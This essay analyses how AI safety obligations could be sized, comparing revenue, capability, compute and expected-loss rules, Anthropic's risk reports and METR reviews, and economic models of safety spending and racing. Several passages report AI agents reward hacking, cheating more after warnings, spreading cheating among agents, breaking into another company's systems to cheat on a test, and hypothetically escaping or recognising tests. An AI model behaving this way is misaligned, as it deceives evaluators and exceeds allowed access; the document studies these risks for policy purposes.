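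It is less clear whether deleting a colleague's file has anything to do with catastrophe. The argument that it does appears in the headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. It has some support from research Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to behave badly in more serious ways, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Ordinary cheating has also already led to a real attack on another company, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test.

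However, most misbehaviour by AI agents is minor. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user-reported incidents. Its classifier rated 79% of them negligible or minor and 3.4% severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The reports are unverified, and even the severe ones usually fall far short of a disaster that kills 50 people. A model that constantly cuts corners could still never attempt anything terrible, and one that behaves perfectly on office tasks could still help a persistent terrorist.

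A cheating rate also isn't a fixed property of a model. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The rate fell from 33.0% with ordinary instructions to 8.5% with the strictest, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. Four models, however, cheated more after a warning. Researchers at AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, use an AI monitor to find cheating and treat the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some.

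Whether an agent cheats also depends on the agents around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A developer that runs hundreds of agents together could therefore have a much higher t than tests of a single agent suggest. The OpenAI agents on the bulletin board were in this situation.

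Cheating also makes capability harder to measure. In Kouremetis's baseline condition, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating inflated some models' scores up to fivefold. If a regulator had set a hacking threshold at a 40% pass rate, a model could have crossed it while solving far fewer tasks without cheating. That error at least errs toward caution, since a model that finds the answer by probing the test's infrastructure has shown a different kind of hacking ability.

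### The same model with different safeguards

In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, as Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which must apply for access. A test of the underlying capability would give both the same score.

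The difference in residual risk depends on how many people can reach each one. Suppose 10 million people use Fable and 5,000 use Mythos, and one user in a million wants to make a biological weapon. Suppose also that the safeguards miss 1% of such attempts on Fable and 50% on Mythos:

| | Users | Expected attempts a year | Share missed | Expected attempts that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable | 10,000,000 | 10 | 1% | 0.1 |
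| Mythos, restricted | 5,000 | 0.005 | 50% | 0.0025 |
| Mythos, open to everyone | 10,000,000 | 10 | 50% | 5 |

On these invented figures, the less guarded version is 40 times safer than Fable while access is restricted, and 50 times more dangerous if Anthropic opens it to everyone. A rule based only on capability would not account for either effect.

Gray Swan's misuse tests show how hard m is to measure. A single attack has a 2.9% chance of getting past the biological safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance with Gemini 4 Neon, which makes Astra about twice as safe per attempt. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have a 77% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 96% chance against Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer may ban the user after the third one. But Faisal reports that Gray Swan found these safeguards weaken under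 sustained pressure, so the single-attempt figure probably understates the risk.

Capability is the better basis for some obligations. If someone stole the weights of the underlying model, it would make no difference whether Anthropic sold it as Fable or Mythos, because the thief could run it without Anthropic's filters and without applying for access. Protection against theft should therefore depend on what the model can do, while the filters on a particular service can depend on who uses it.

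### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Regulators often want to know a model's capability before it exists, and compute is the obvious substitute. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) makes a good case for using it. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2. If that trend continued, only the largest companies could afford a frontier training run, so regulators could concentrate on five to ten of them and leave everyone else alone. Those companies could also afford to comply.

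Belfield's argument assumes that more compute will continue to drive progress, and Belfield accepts that it would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or companies could spread training over many sites. The first of these conditions now seems to hold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats overall capability as training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods:

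effective compute = training compute × compute multiplier

Suppose training compute and the multiplier each used to triple every year, so effective compute grew ninefold. If progress doubles in speed, effective compute grows as much in one year as it used to in two, or 81-fold (9 × 9). If training compute still only triples, the multiplier has to grow 27-fold. A regulator who counts training operations would see only the threefold rise. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed.

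Distillation is another problem, because a small model trained on the outputs of a large one picks up much of the large one's skill. If training the large model took 2 × 10^26 operations and training the small one takes 5 × 10^24, the small one is below even the EU's threshold. Counting the large model's operations towards the small model's total would close this gap, but a start-up that bought some outputs from OpenAI would then have to add computation that it didn't pay for and couldn't measure. Bommasani and colleagues mention large-scale synthetic data, which is training data generated by models, as a similar accounting problem.

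Models also use more computation after training than they used to. If a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a system on one attempt, 50 independent attempts give it a 92% chance of at least one success. An attacker who can check whether an attempt worked only needs to pay for the extra attempts, and the computation used to train the model stays the same. Letting the model reason longer before each answer has a similar effect.

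Bommasani and colleagues add that models for text, images and video need very different amounts of compute, and that training compute doesn't measure how a developer distributes a model. They conclude that regulators should use training compute, if at all, as an easy first filter to find developers that deserve a closer look. This seems right, but a filter has to catch most of the dangerous models to be useful. If most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations, as one of Anthropic's founders has said, California's filter is already missing many models.

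Direct tests also have trouble keeping up with new models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Once every new model passes a test, regulators can no longer use it to tell which model is stronger.

### Anthropic's own risk estimates

If anyone could reliably estimate n, t, a, m and L, an expected-loss rule would be better than any of these substitutes. Anthropic has come closer than most companies to trying to make such estimates. It published its second risk report in August 2026, and METR then reviewed the part about AI that speeds up AI research.

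As Cotra summarises Anthropic's safety policy, the company crosses a threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic's public report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in a private version that METR read. The central estimate there was just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators.

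In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold. METR also thought that describing the acceleration as "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is only 1.5%, which would hardly matter if obligations rose smoothly with acceleration, but with a threshold it determines which side the company is on. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

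METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. Its staff spent over eleven weeks there and conducted about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. These estimates cover only the speed of progress on a set of tests, which is much easier to measure than the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

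Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern for safety as well as for business. But without that evidence, the public has to rely on METR's judgement, and a regulator using risk estimates would need at least as much access as METR had.

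Other parts of Anthropic's estimates have also changed. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the previous report, from February 2026, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. By August, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary, notes that Anthropic also revised its view of known chemical and biological weapons after it discovered an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers. For almost a year, m in the formula had been higher than the company thought.

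Ratings in words can't determine how much a company owes either. If "very low" means one in 100,000 a year and "low" means one in 1,000, the expected annual loss from a $1 trillion disaster is $10 million for "very low" and $1 billion for "low". Someone else might assign lower probabilities to both ratings.

A regulator would also have to decide whether to charge for absolute risk or for marginal risk, which is the amount a company's models add given that other companies' models exist. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praises Anthropic for considering both. Suppose three companies sell equally dangerous models, any one of which would be enough for a terrorist, and the expected loss is $300 million a year. If one company withdrew its model, the terrorist would use another, so each company's marginal risk is close to zero. All three would owe almost nothing under a rule based on marginal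 risk, while an equal split of the absolute risk would charge each of them $100 million. The equal split seems much better, because the marginal rule removes every company's obligation when the danger is most widespread.

Risk estimates still have some value. METR agreed with the August report that catastrophic risk was low, and after criticizing the February report, it expected Anthropic to update the public version. Outside review probably improves the estimates. But they are too imprecise to multiply by a trillion dollars, and banks' records suggest that the estimates would become less accurate if a lower one saved the company money.

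### Different thresholds for different aims

Bommasani and colleagues avoid choosing a single winner. They sort thresholds into four kinds and advise lawmakers to choose the one that fits the aim of the rule:

| Threshold | Possible AI measure | US or EU precedent | Part of the formula it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | Businesses with at most 10 employees are partly exempt from keeping injury logs | None directly |
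| Cost | Training compute | Plants that could emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year need a permit | a, roughly |
| Model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | a, and sometimes t |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | Platforms with 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties | n |

An exemption based on head count or revenue makes sense if lawmakers want to protect start-ups. If they want to prevent misuse of a dangerous ability, they should test for that ability, and if they are worried about large-scale disruption, they should look at how widely people use the model. Each measure has practical problems. Nobody has settled which tests are trustworthy enough for law, and the developer of an open-weight model may not know how many people use it. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want regulators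 to be able to replace a measure as well as change its threshold.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that regulation should cover companies according to how much they spend on AI research and development. They argue that the danger comes from what a company does as a whole, including how it protects its models and uses them internally. The summer's break-ins support the point about internal use, because no rule on the release of models would have applied to the agents involved.

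Assessing a whole company's risk also seems feasible. In February and March 2026, METR piloted an assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, rather than from any one model, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*.

Research spending is better than revenue for finding companies like Developer B, whose $3 billion budget would be hard to hide. It is worse at finding companies like Developer C, which might distil a dangerous model for $200 million. It is also a poor measure of how much safety work a company owes, because risk doesn't double when a developer doubles its research budget to study weather forecasting, or halve when better methods halve its costs. Ball and Ramakrishnan's basis therefore works well as a trigger for safety obligations, provided that something else catches cheap but capable models.

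### Ranking the three developers

A comparison of Developers A, B and C needs a lot of assumptions, especially for the expected-loss rule.

The revenue rule requires each developer to spend 5% of its yearly revenue on safety. The capability rule's threshold is assumed to lie between A's model, which is a generation behind, and C's, which is close to the frontier. A developer above the threshold must have strong safeguards against misuse, theft and escape, while one below it only has to run the tests. The expected-loss rule requires each developer to spend 10% of the loss it would be expected to cause without that spending, with a catastrophe assumed to cost $1 trillion.

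For A and C, an occasion is a person seeking help with a mass-casualty attack. A has far more users, so we assume 1,000 such people a year for A and 100 for C. For B, an occasion is a long task in which an agent has enough access to B's computers to escape, and B runs 100,000 of these a year. C's users can retrain their copies to refuse nothing and remove every safeguard, so t and m are both 1 for C.

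| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasions a year (n) | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| Tendency (t) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| Ability (a) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Share that safeguards miss (m) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| Yearly chance of a catastrophe | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected loss | $100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion |

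The three rules then give very different results:

| Rule | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of revenue | $2 billion | $0 | $15 million | A, C, B |
| Capability threshold | Tests only | Strong safeguards | Strong safeguards | B and C, then A |
| 10% of expected loss | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion | C, B, A |

The revenue rule raises the most money, but 99% of it comes from the developer with the lowest expected loss. Under the expected-loss rule, C would owe more than three times its revenue, which it can't pay. C could instead keep the weights of its next model on its own servers. If its tendency and safeguards then matched A's, its expected loss would fall to $100 million and its obligation to $10 million. Of the three rules, only the expected-loss rule makes C owe more if it releases the weights. The capability threshold would probably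 also stop the release, but only because C couldn't meet its requirements.

The ranking under the expected-loss rule depends heavily on how often B's agents try to escape. B becomes the most dangerous of the three if they try on more than one occasion in 1,000, instead of the assumed one in 10,000, and the least dangerous if they try on fewer than one in 100,000. Uncertainty that large is realistic for a model no outsider has tested, since even the cheating rates in Gray Swan's table differ by a factor of almost 80. To show with 95% confidence that the rate of escape attempts is below one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 realistic runs without an attempt, and a model that could recognise the test might pass all of them.

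C's ranking above A is more robust, because C would still have the higher expected loss if it had only two malicious users a year and A had 1,000.

The capability threshold ranks B and C above A in all of these cases, and nobody has to estimate how often B's agents try to escape. It would be too strict for B if the rate were below one in 100,000. B is much better placed than a regulator to gather evidence of such a low rate, and could then ask for lighter duties.

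## How large the safety share should be: the economic models

The rules that ranked Developers A, B and C used invented rates of 5% of revenue and 10% of expected loss. Economists have tried to work out what such rates should be. In most of their models, a company or country should keep spending on safety until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm. The answers differ widely because the models count different people's losses and make different assumptions about how well the spending works.

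### A ceiling of 37%

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. Without extra security, the company's expected loss, E, is the chance of an attack times the chance that it succeeds times the damage. They assumed that each additional dollar spent on security lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, but by less than the previous dollar did.

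In one of their two classes of security problem, each dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. If the company spends z, its total cost is the loss it still expects plus the spending:

total cost = E × e^(−az) + z

where a measures how well security works. The cost is lowest when z = ln(aE)/a, so the best spending as a share of the expected loss is

z/E = ln(aE)/(aE)

This share peaks at 1/e, or about 37%, when aE equals e (about 2.72). If aE is below 1, the company should spend nothing on safety.

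In the other class, returns diminish faster and the share also stays below 37%. In its simplest version, the limit is 25%. A company with an expected loss of $400,000, whose first $100,000 of security would halve the risk, should spend exactly $100,000, because another $100,000 would reduce the expected loss by only about $67,000, from $200,000 to about $133,000.

The 37% is a ceiling, and the best share is often much lower. Suppose every $1 million of yearly spending halves the risk:

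| Expected loss a year | Best spending | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0 | 0% |
| $4 million | $1.5 million | 37% |
| $10 million | $2.8 million | 28% |
| $100 million | $6.1 million | 6.1% |
| $1 billion | $9.4 million | 0.9% |

From the second row to the last, the expected loss grows 250-fold, but the best level of spending grows only about sixfold. A rule that set spending at 10% of expected loss would require too little in the second row ($0.4 million) and more than ten times the best level in the last ($100 million). So the model supports scaling safety spending with risk, but not as a fixed share of expected loss.

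Gordon and Loeb also found that a company may do best to leave its most vulnerable information unprotected. In one of their examples, the company should spend nothing if an attack would succeed more than about 70% of the time, because security would barely help. An AI developer with an unsolved safety problem is in a different position because it can also decide not to build or release the model, an option the formula leaves out.

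### Exceptions to the ceiling

The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), where Gordon and Loeb worked, described spending more than 37% of the expected loss as generally uneconomical. But Gordon and Loeb had proved this limit only for their two classes, and left open whether it held for every problem that met their assumptions.

It doesn't hold in general. Willemson, in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, describes an earlier family of problems in which a finite sum, b, removes the risk completely:

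remaining loss = E × (1 − z/b)^k, with k above 1

Suppose E and b are both $100 million and k is 2. Spending $50 million leaves a quarter of the risk, for a total cost of $75 million, the lowest possible. The best share is therefore 50%. If k is 1.1 and b is $90 million, the best share is about 78%. Strictly, this family breaks the assumption that no amount of money removes all risk, but Willemson can fix this by slightly changing the end of the curve.

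Gordon and Loeb acknowledged that fixed costs can also push spending over the limit. If a company with an expected loss of $100 million has to spend $30 million before security does anything, the best share of that loss to spend rises by 30 percentage points, provided the spending is still worthwhile. This could matter for AI, since a research programme may achieve almost nothing until it solves its problem. Willemson considers the evidence weak for any particular curve relating spending to risk, even in computer security, where companies are attacked all the time, and there is hardly any such evidence for AI catastrophes.

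### Counting only the company's own loss

A more serious problem for AI is that E includes only the company's own expected loss. In the earlier example of a $1 trillion disaster, a company worth $50 billion did best for itself by spending $1.8 million a year on safety. That is 36% of its own expected loss of $5 million, almost at the ceiling, but less than 2% of the world's expected loss of $100 million.

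The best amount for the company and outsiders combined was $6.1 million, or 122% of the company's own expected loss. A board that treated 37% as a limit would refuse to spend that much. The formula still works if E includes the harm to outsiders, but then the company needs a legal reason to count that harm, such as liability or a direct requirement.

Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophes from their model. They assumed a company is indifferent between a certain loss and a gamble with the same average loss, which they considered unrealistic for very large losses. A company that wanted to avoid such gambles would spend more. Their result helps a company decide how much to spend on protecting a customer list, but it gives AI companies no reason to cap spending on preventing disasters.

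### One percent of national income

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, counts the losses of a whole population. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. This means, for example, that 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a danger expected to kill one of them, not that a particular person's life has a price of $10 million. At the same rate, a person would pay $100,000, or 1% of $10 million, to avoid a 1% chance of death.

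That is more than a year of US gross domestic product (GDP) per person, which is about $85,000. But people would be paying to protect the rest of their lives, so they could spread the cost. Over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP per person.

People would pay this much only if the money removed the whole risk. To allow for spending that works less well, Jones derives a formula for s, the best share of income to spend on reducing the risk:

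s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so $10 million is about 180 years of an average American's consumption. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so s is also about 1.8%.

Jones then lets effectiveness change with the amount spent. In the main case, there is a 1% chance of extinction after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best share is then 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years. The table changes one assumption at a time:

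| Assumption | Best share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% |
| Future people also count | 29.5% |

The best share can fall as safety spending becomes more effective. It falls from 15.8% to 12.5% when spending is very effective, because society can then remove most of the removable risk for less money. If spending barely reduces the risk, society should spend nothing on safety. The best share is also zero if the risk is only 0.1% and the other assumptions are unchanged.

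The row for future people includes a future population as large as today's, with each life valued at twice the remaining life of an average American. This triples what is at stake but doesn't quite double the share, because extra spending has diminishing returns. Counting many more future generations would raise the share further, but Jones's case for spending doesn't depend on them.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions, including risks from 0% to 2%. When only people alive today counted, the best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. When future people also counted, the average rose to 18.4%, and the best share was zero in only 15% of the simulations. The 65% figure depends on the ranges Jones chose, since nobody has measured how much spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk. The range for risk, at least,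 is cautious, because AI researchers' median estimates of existential risk in a survey Jones cites were 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

### From a country to a company

One percent of US GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, about seven times the combined revenue of Developers A, B and C. Jones's result doesn't determine how to divide such a sum. If the government divided it in proportion to revenue, A would owe 99%. If it used the expected losses assumed earlier, C would owe 90%, or about $260 billion on revenue of $300 million.

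Safety funding could come entirely from the government rather than from AI companies. Taxpayers' lives are at risk, and some useful measures, such as stockpiling vaccines, are the government's job anyway. Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research. A company's tax would depend on its computing power, and the government could give the money to whoever does the best research.

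The calculation is still a useful check on whether total spending is anywhere near adequate. If the country spent a total of $3 billion a year on safety research, that would be about 0.01% of GDP, and Jones's estimates would support a large increase even if they were ten times too high.

### Why richer societies should spend a larger share

The strongest theoretical argument for tying safety investment to resources comes from models of economic growth. Charles Jones's 2016 paper *Life and Growth* divides research between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) divides scientists between producing consumption and improving safety technology. In both models, a society should shift resources towards safety as it grows richer, provided the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough.

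The formula from Jones (2025) shows why. Jones assumes that when people's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth only a quarter as much to them. They would then give up four times as many dollars for the same protection, although they have only twice as many. Suppose effectiveness stays at 0.01, the risk at 1% and the enjoyment people expect from the rest of their lives at its present level:

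| Consumption per person | Value of a life | In years of consumption | Best safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $56,000 | $10 million | 180 | 1.8% |
| $112,000 | $40 million | 360 | 3.5% |
| $224,000 | $160 million | 720 | 6.7% |

When consumption quadruples, safety spending rises about fifteenfold, so it grows as a share of consumption. This happens because an extra dollar of consumption is worth less to people as they get richer, while they still need to survive to enjoy any of it. A third car, for example, adds little to a person's life. If the value of an extra dollar fell much more slowly, the safety share might not rise at all.

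This argument is about the wealth of the people at risk. Developer A's revenue doesn't make its neighbours' lives more valuable, and an escaped model would kill the same people whether its developer was rich or poor. The growth models therefore support stricter requirements for every developer as a country gets richer, for example through a higher value of life in cost-benefit tests, but not a higher rate for a company merely because it sells more.

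Faster growth can also be safer. Jones describes later work in which Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggest that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face great danger but too poor to spend enough on safety. Faster growth could shorten this period, but only if society spends its new wealth on safety. A developer has little reason of its own to do so when most of the damage would fall on others.

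### Dividing an AI company's compute

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies what share of its computing power one AI company should give to safety research. The model covers a dangerous 18-month period that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at almost all mental work. At the start, the company uses 50% of its computing power for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months.

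Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. Half of this learning needs no reserved compute, since the company also learns from studying the models it has released. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share:

speed of learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety's share ÷ 5%)

Raising the share from 5% to 20% therefore makes learning only 50% faster.

A regulator then looks for the division of compute that makes a catastrophe least likely. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise get over the 18 months, and no new ability may arrive more than a year late. If capability research keeps its 50%, the results are:

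| Rule | Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Constant share | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| One change, after about 12 months | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52% |
| Twelve steps | More than a third at first, falling to 5% | The rest | 51% |

The constant share of 14.8% amounts to about 23% of the compute used for both kinds of research, compared with the 6% that Anthropic reported for one week in July 2026.

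If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25% instead of 75%, the twelve-step rule lowers it to 14%. Gan calls the total danger over the whole period H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). The rule cuts H by almost half from either starting point. The size of the cut comes from the assumptions about learning, so the model can't help anyone decide whether the true starting chance is 75%, 25% or 1%.

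### Who gives up the compute

Extra safety compute has to come from either customers or capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their service for a while without delaying better models. If it comes from capability research, those models arrive later, which gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate, but the company also spends longer at each dangerous level of ability.

At the constant share of 14.8%, moving one more unit of compute from capability research to safety reduces the danger 25% more than moving it from customers. But taking compute from capability research also delays the end of the dangerous period, after which the company no longer needs that research and could use its compute to serve customers. If the company can make that switch immediately, customers' share jumps to 95%, so each month of delay deprives them of a lot of compute, and it is better to take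 the compute for safety from customers. If the company can't use the freed compute for customers, delay does much less harm. The best constant rule then lowers capability research to 40.7%, gives safety 14.3% and leaves customers at 45%, with a 55% chance of catastrophe.

Gan also finds that if capability research starts with more than about 64% of compute, some of the extra safety compute should come from it, whatever happens afterwards. Anthropic's securities filing implies that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so capability research's share could be below 64%. The figure is still a reason to slow capability research before rationing customers further.

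The case for slowing capability research is stronger when customers can be asked to sacrifice more. If the limit on their losses rises from 11.5% to 69.1% of the value of their services, rules that take compute only from customers still leave a 30% chance of catastrophe. Rules that also cut capability research lower that chance to 21% if the freed compute can serve customers immediately, and to 14.5% if it can't. Once customers have little compute left, each further unit they lose is worth a lot to them.

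### Early or late

Knowledge gained in the first month protects against danger in all 18 months, so it helps much more than knowledge gained in the last month. Customers also lose less when safety research is done early, because the company's models are weaker and it has less compute to serve them with. In the table, the company uses about 5% less compute for safety over the whole period under the rule with one change than under the constant share, yet the chance of catastrophe is more than five percentage points lower.

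Gan's safety share, relative to what customers receive, therefore falls as AI gets stronger, whereas the growth models' safety share rises as society gets richer. The growth models assume that extra consumption becomes less valuable over time, but Gan's regulator gives a unit of service the same weight at every date. In Gan's main case, the danger ends after 18 months, so there is less and less left for safety knowledge to protect. Gan also assumes that learning depends on safety's share of compute, not on the amount, so the company learns as much from a 20% share in the first month as in the last, when that share is about eight times as much compute.

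That last assumption is doubtful, because some experiments need a certain amount of compute, whatever share of the total that is. If safety research that uses compute benefits as the company's total compute grows, the case for starting early is weaker, though the shrinking danger is still a reason to do so. Safety work could also become far more productive once researchers have stronger models to study. The share should then rise, but only if productivity grows by more than about 5.5% a month.

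The two results are compatible. A country could raise its safety spending over decades as it grows richer and still want an AI company to do most of the safety research early in a dangerous 18 months. But Gan's result conflicts with the proposal for safety research to reach 25% of compute at 205 points on Epoch AI's capability index, just below the level of top experts. Most of the early safety research in Gan's model would be over by then, so a company that waited for the threshold would miss the period when safety research helps most.

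### What a constant share costs

A constant share is easier to write into law than one with twelve steps. Gan considers 13 possibilities for how safety research works to find out what a regulator loses by choosing a constant share without knowing which is true. In some, for example, safety research is much less productive, or its findings lose value as models get stronger. In the ten where safety research doesn't also make models more capable, the best constant share chosen in advance is within 0.28 percentage points of the best one chosen with full knowledge.

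This comparison covers only constant shares. In the main case, switching from a constant share to the twelve-step rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost seven percentage points. A regulator therefore loses little by being unsure how productive safety research is, but refusing to vary the share over time makes catastrophe considerably more likely.

If safety research also speeds up new models, moving compute to it causes less delay and customers sacrifice less. A regulator who knew this could require more safety research within the same limits. This capability spillover therefore increases the loss from a regulator's ignorance, by up to 5.9 points at the same limit on customers' sacrifice when the freed compute can serve customers immediately. The model assumes someone has already solved the separate problem of telling the two kinds of work apart.

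None of Gan's percentages is an estimate of real risk. The 75% and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The example also puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% if developers must make a case that their systems are safe. Gan chose to treat that 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, and set the productivity of safety research to match. If danger continues after the 18 months, the best constant rule chosen in advance can leave a 99% chance of catastrophe. The model is useful for comparing ways to divide compute, but changing almost any of its assumptions would change the 14.8%.

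### Why each developer underspends

The company in Gan's model has no private goals and does whatever the regulator asks, but real developers compete. The standard model of that competition comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. Each developer has some ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a developer down, so its score is its ability minus its safety, and the developer with the highest score wins.

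Suppose the leader's ability exceeds its rival's by 0.2, both know this, and a developer gets nothing if the other wins. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.7, the rival could win with a level just below 0.5. The leader would then lower its own level to win, and the two would keep undercutting each other until the rival is at zero and the leader is at 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Both would prefer a safer race, but neither can slow down alone.

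The result is less extreme if losing is less bad. If the loser gets half the value of a safe victory, perhaps because the winner has promised to share its profits, the leader can raise its safety to 0.4 before the rival has a reason to undercut it.

Fear of disaster doesn't stop the race either. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe would ruin a developer no matter which company caused it, so the danger largely cancels out when the developer compares racing with waiting. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a certain number of competitors, companies race to build human-level AI even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Dividing the same total resources among more companies also shifts a larger share of them from safety to speed.

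In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Bueno de Mesquita says that companies may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. This is one explanation for why some AI leaders warn about the technology and ask for regulation while investing billions in it. Companies can support rules for this reason without being public-spirited or trying to keep out competitors.

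### What a common minimum changes

Armstrong and colleagues' model can show the effect of a minimum safety level. Take the same two developers and a minimum of 0.3:

| Rule | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | Leader | 0.2 | 80% |
| Minimum for both | Leader | 0.5 | 50% |
| Minimum for the leader only | Rival | 0.1 | 90% |

When the minimum of 0.3 applies to both companies, the leader goes well beyond it. The rival can't go below the minimum, so the leader can choose up to 0.5 and still win. A common minimum can therefore raise safety at the leading company by more than it requires.

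If the rule exempts the rival, the leader must give up more than its lead, so the rival can win with a safety level of only 0.1. In this model, exempting a close competitor can therefore be worse than having no rule, although exempting a company far behind the leaders does no harm. Developer C is in a similar position to the rival, because its model is close to the frontier but its revenue of $300 million is below California's threshold for the full set of duties. This favours using capability rather than revenue to decide which companies must meet a minimum.

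The model is very simple. It assumes that there is one winner, that everyone's ability is known exactly, and that safety always slows a developer down. But a developer required to spend a minimum share of its compute on safety might take that compute from customers and keep racing. In the White House accord of September 2026, six AI and chip companies committed to safety controls and audits. In Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the accord doesn't slow the race either, because each company can still choose how much compute to put into capability research. A government that wants a slower race as well as more safety research would need to limit capability research too.

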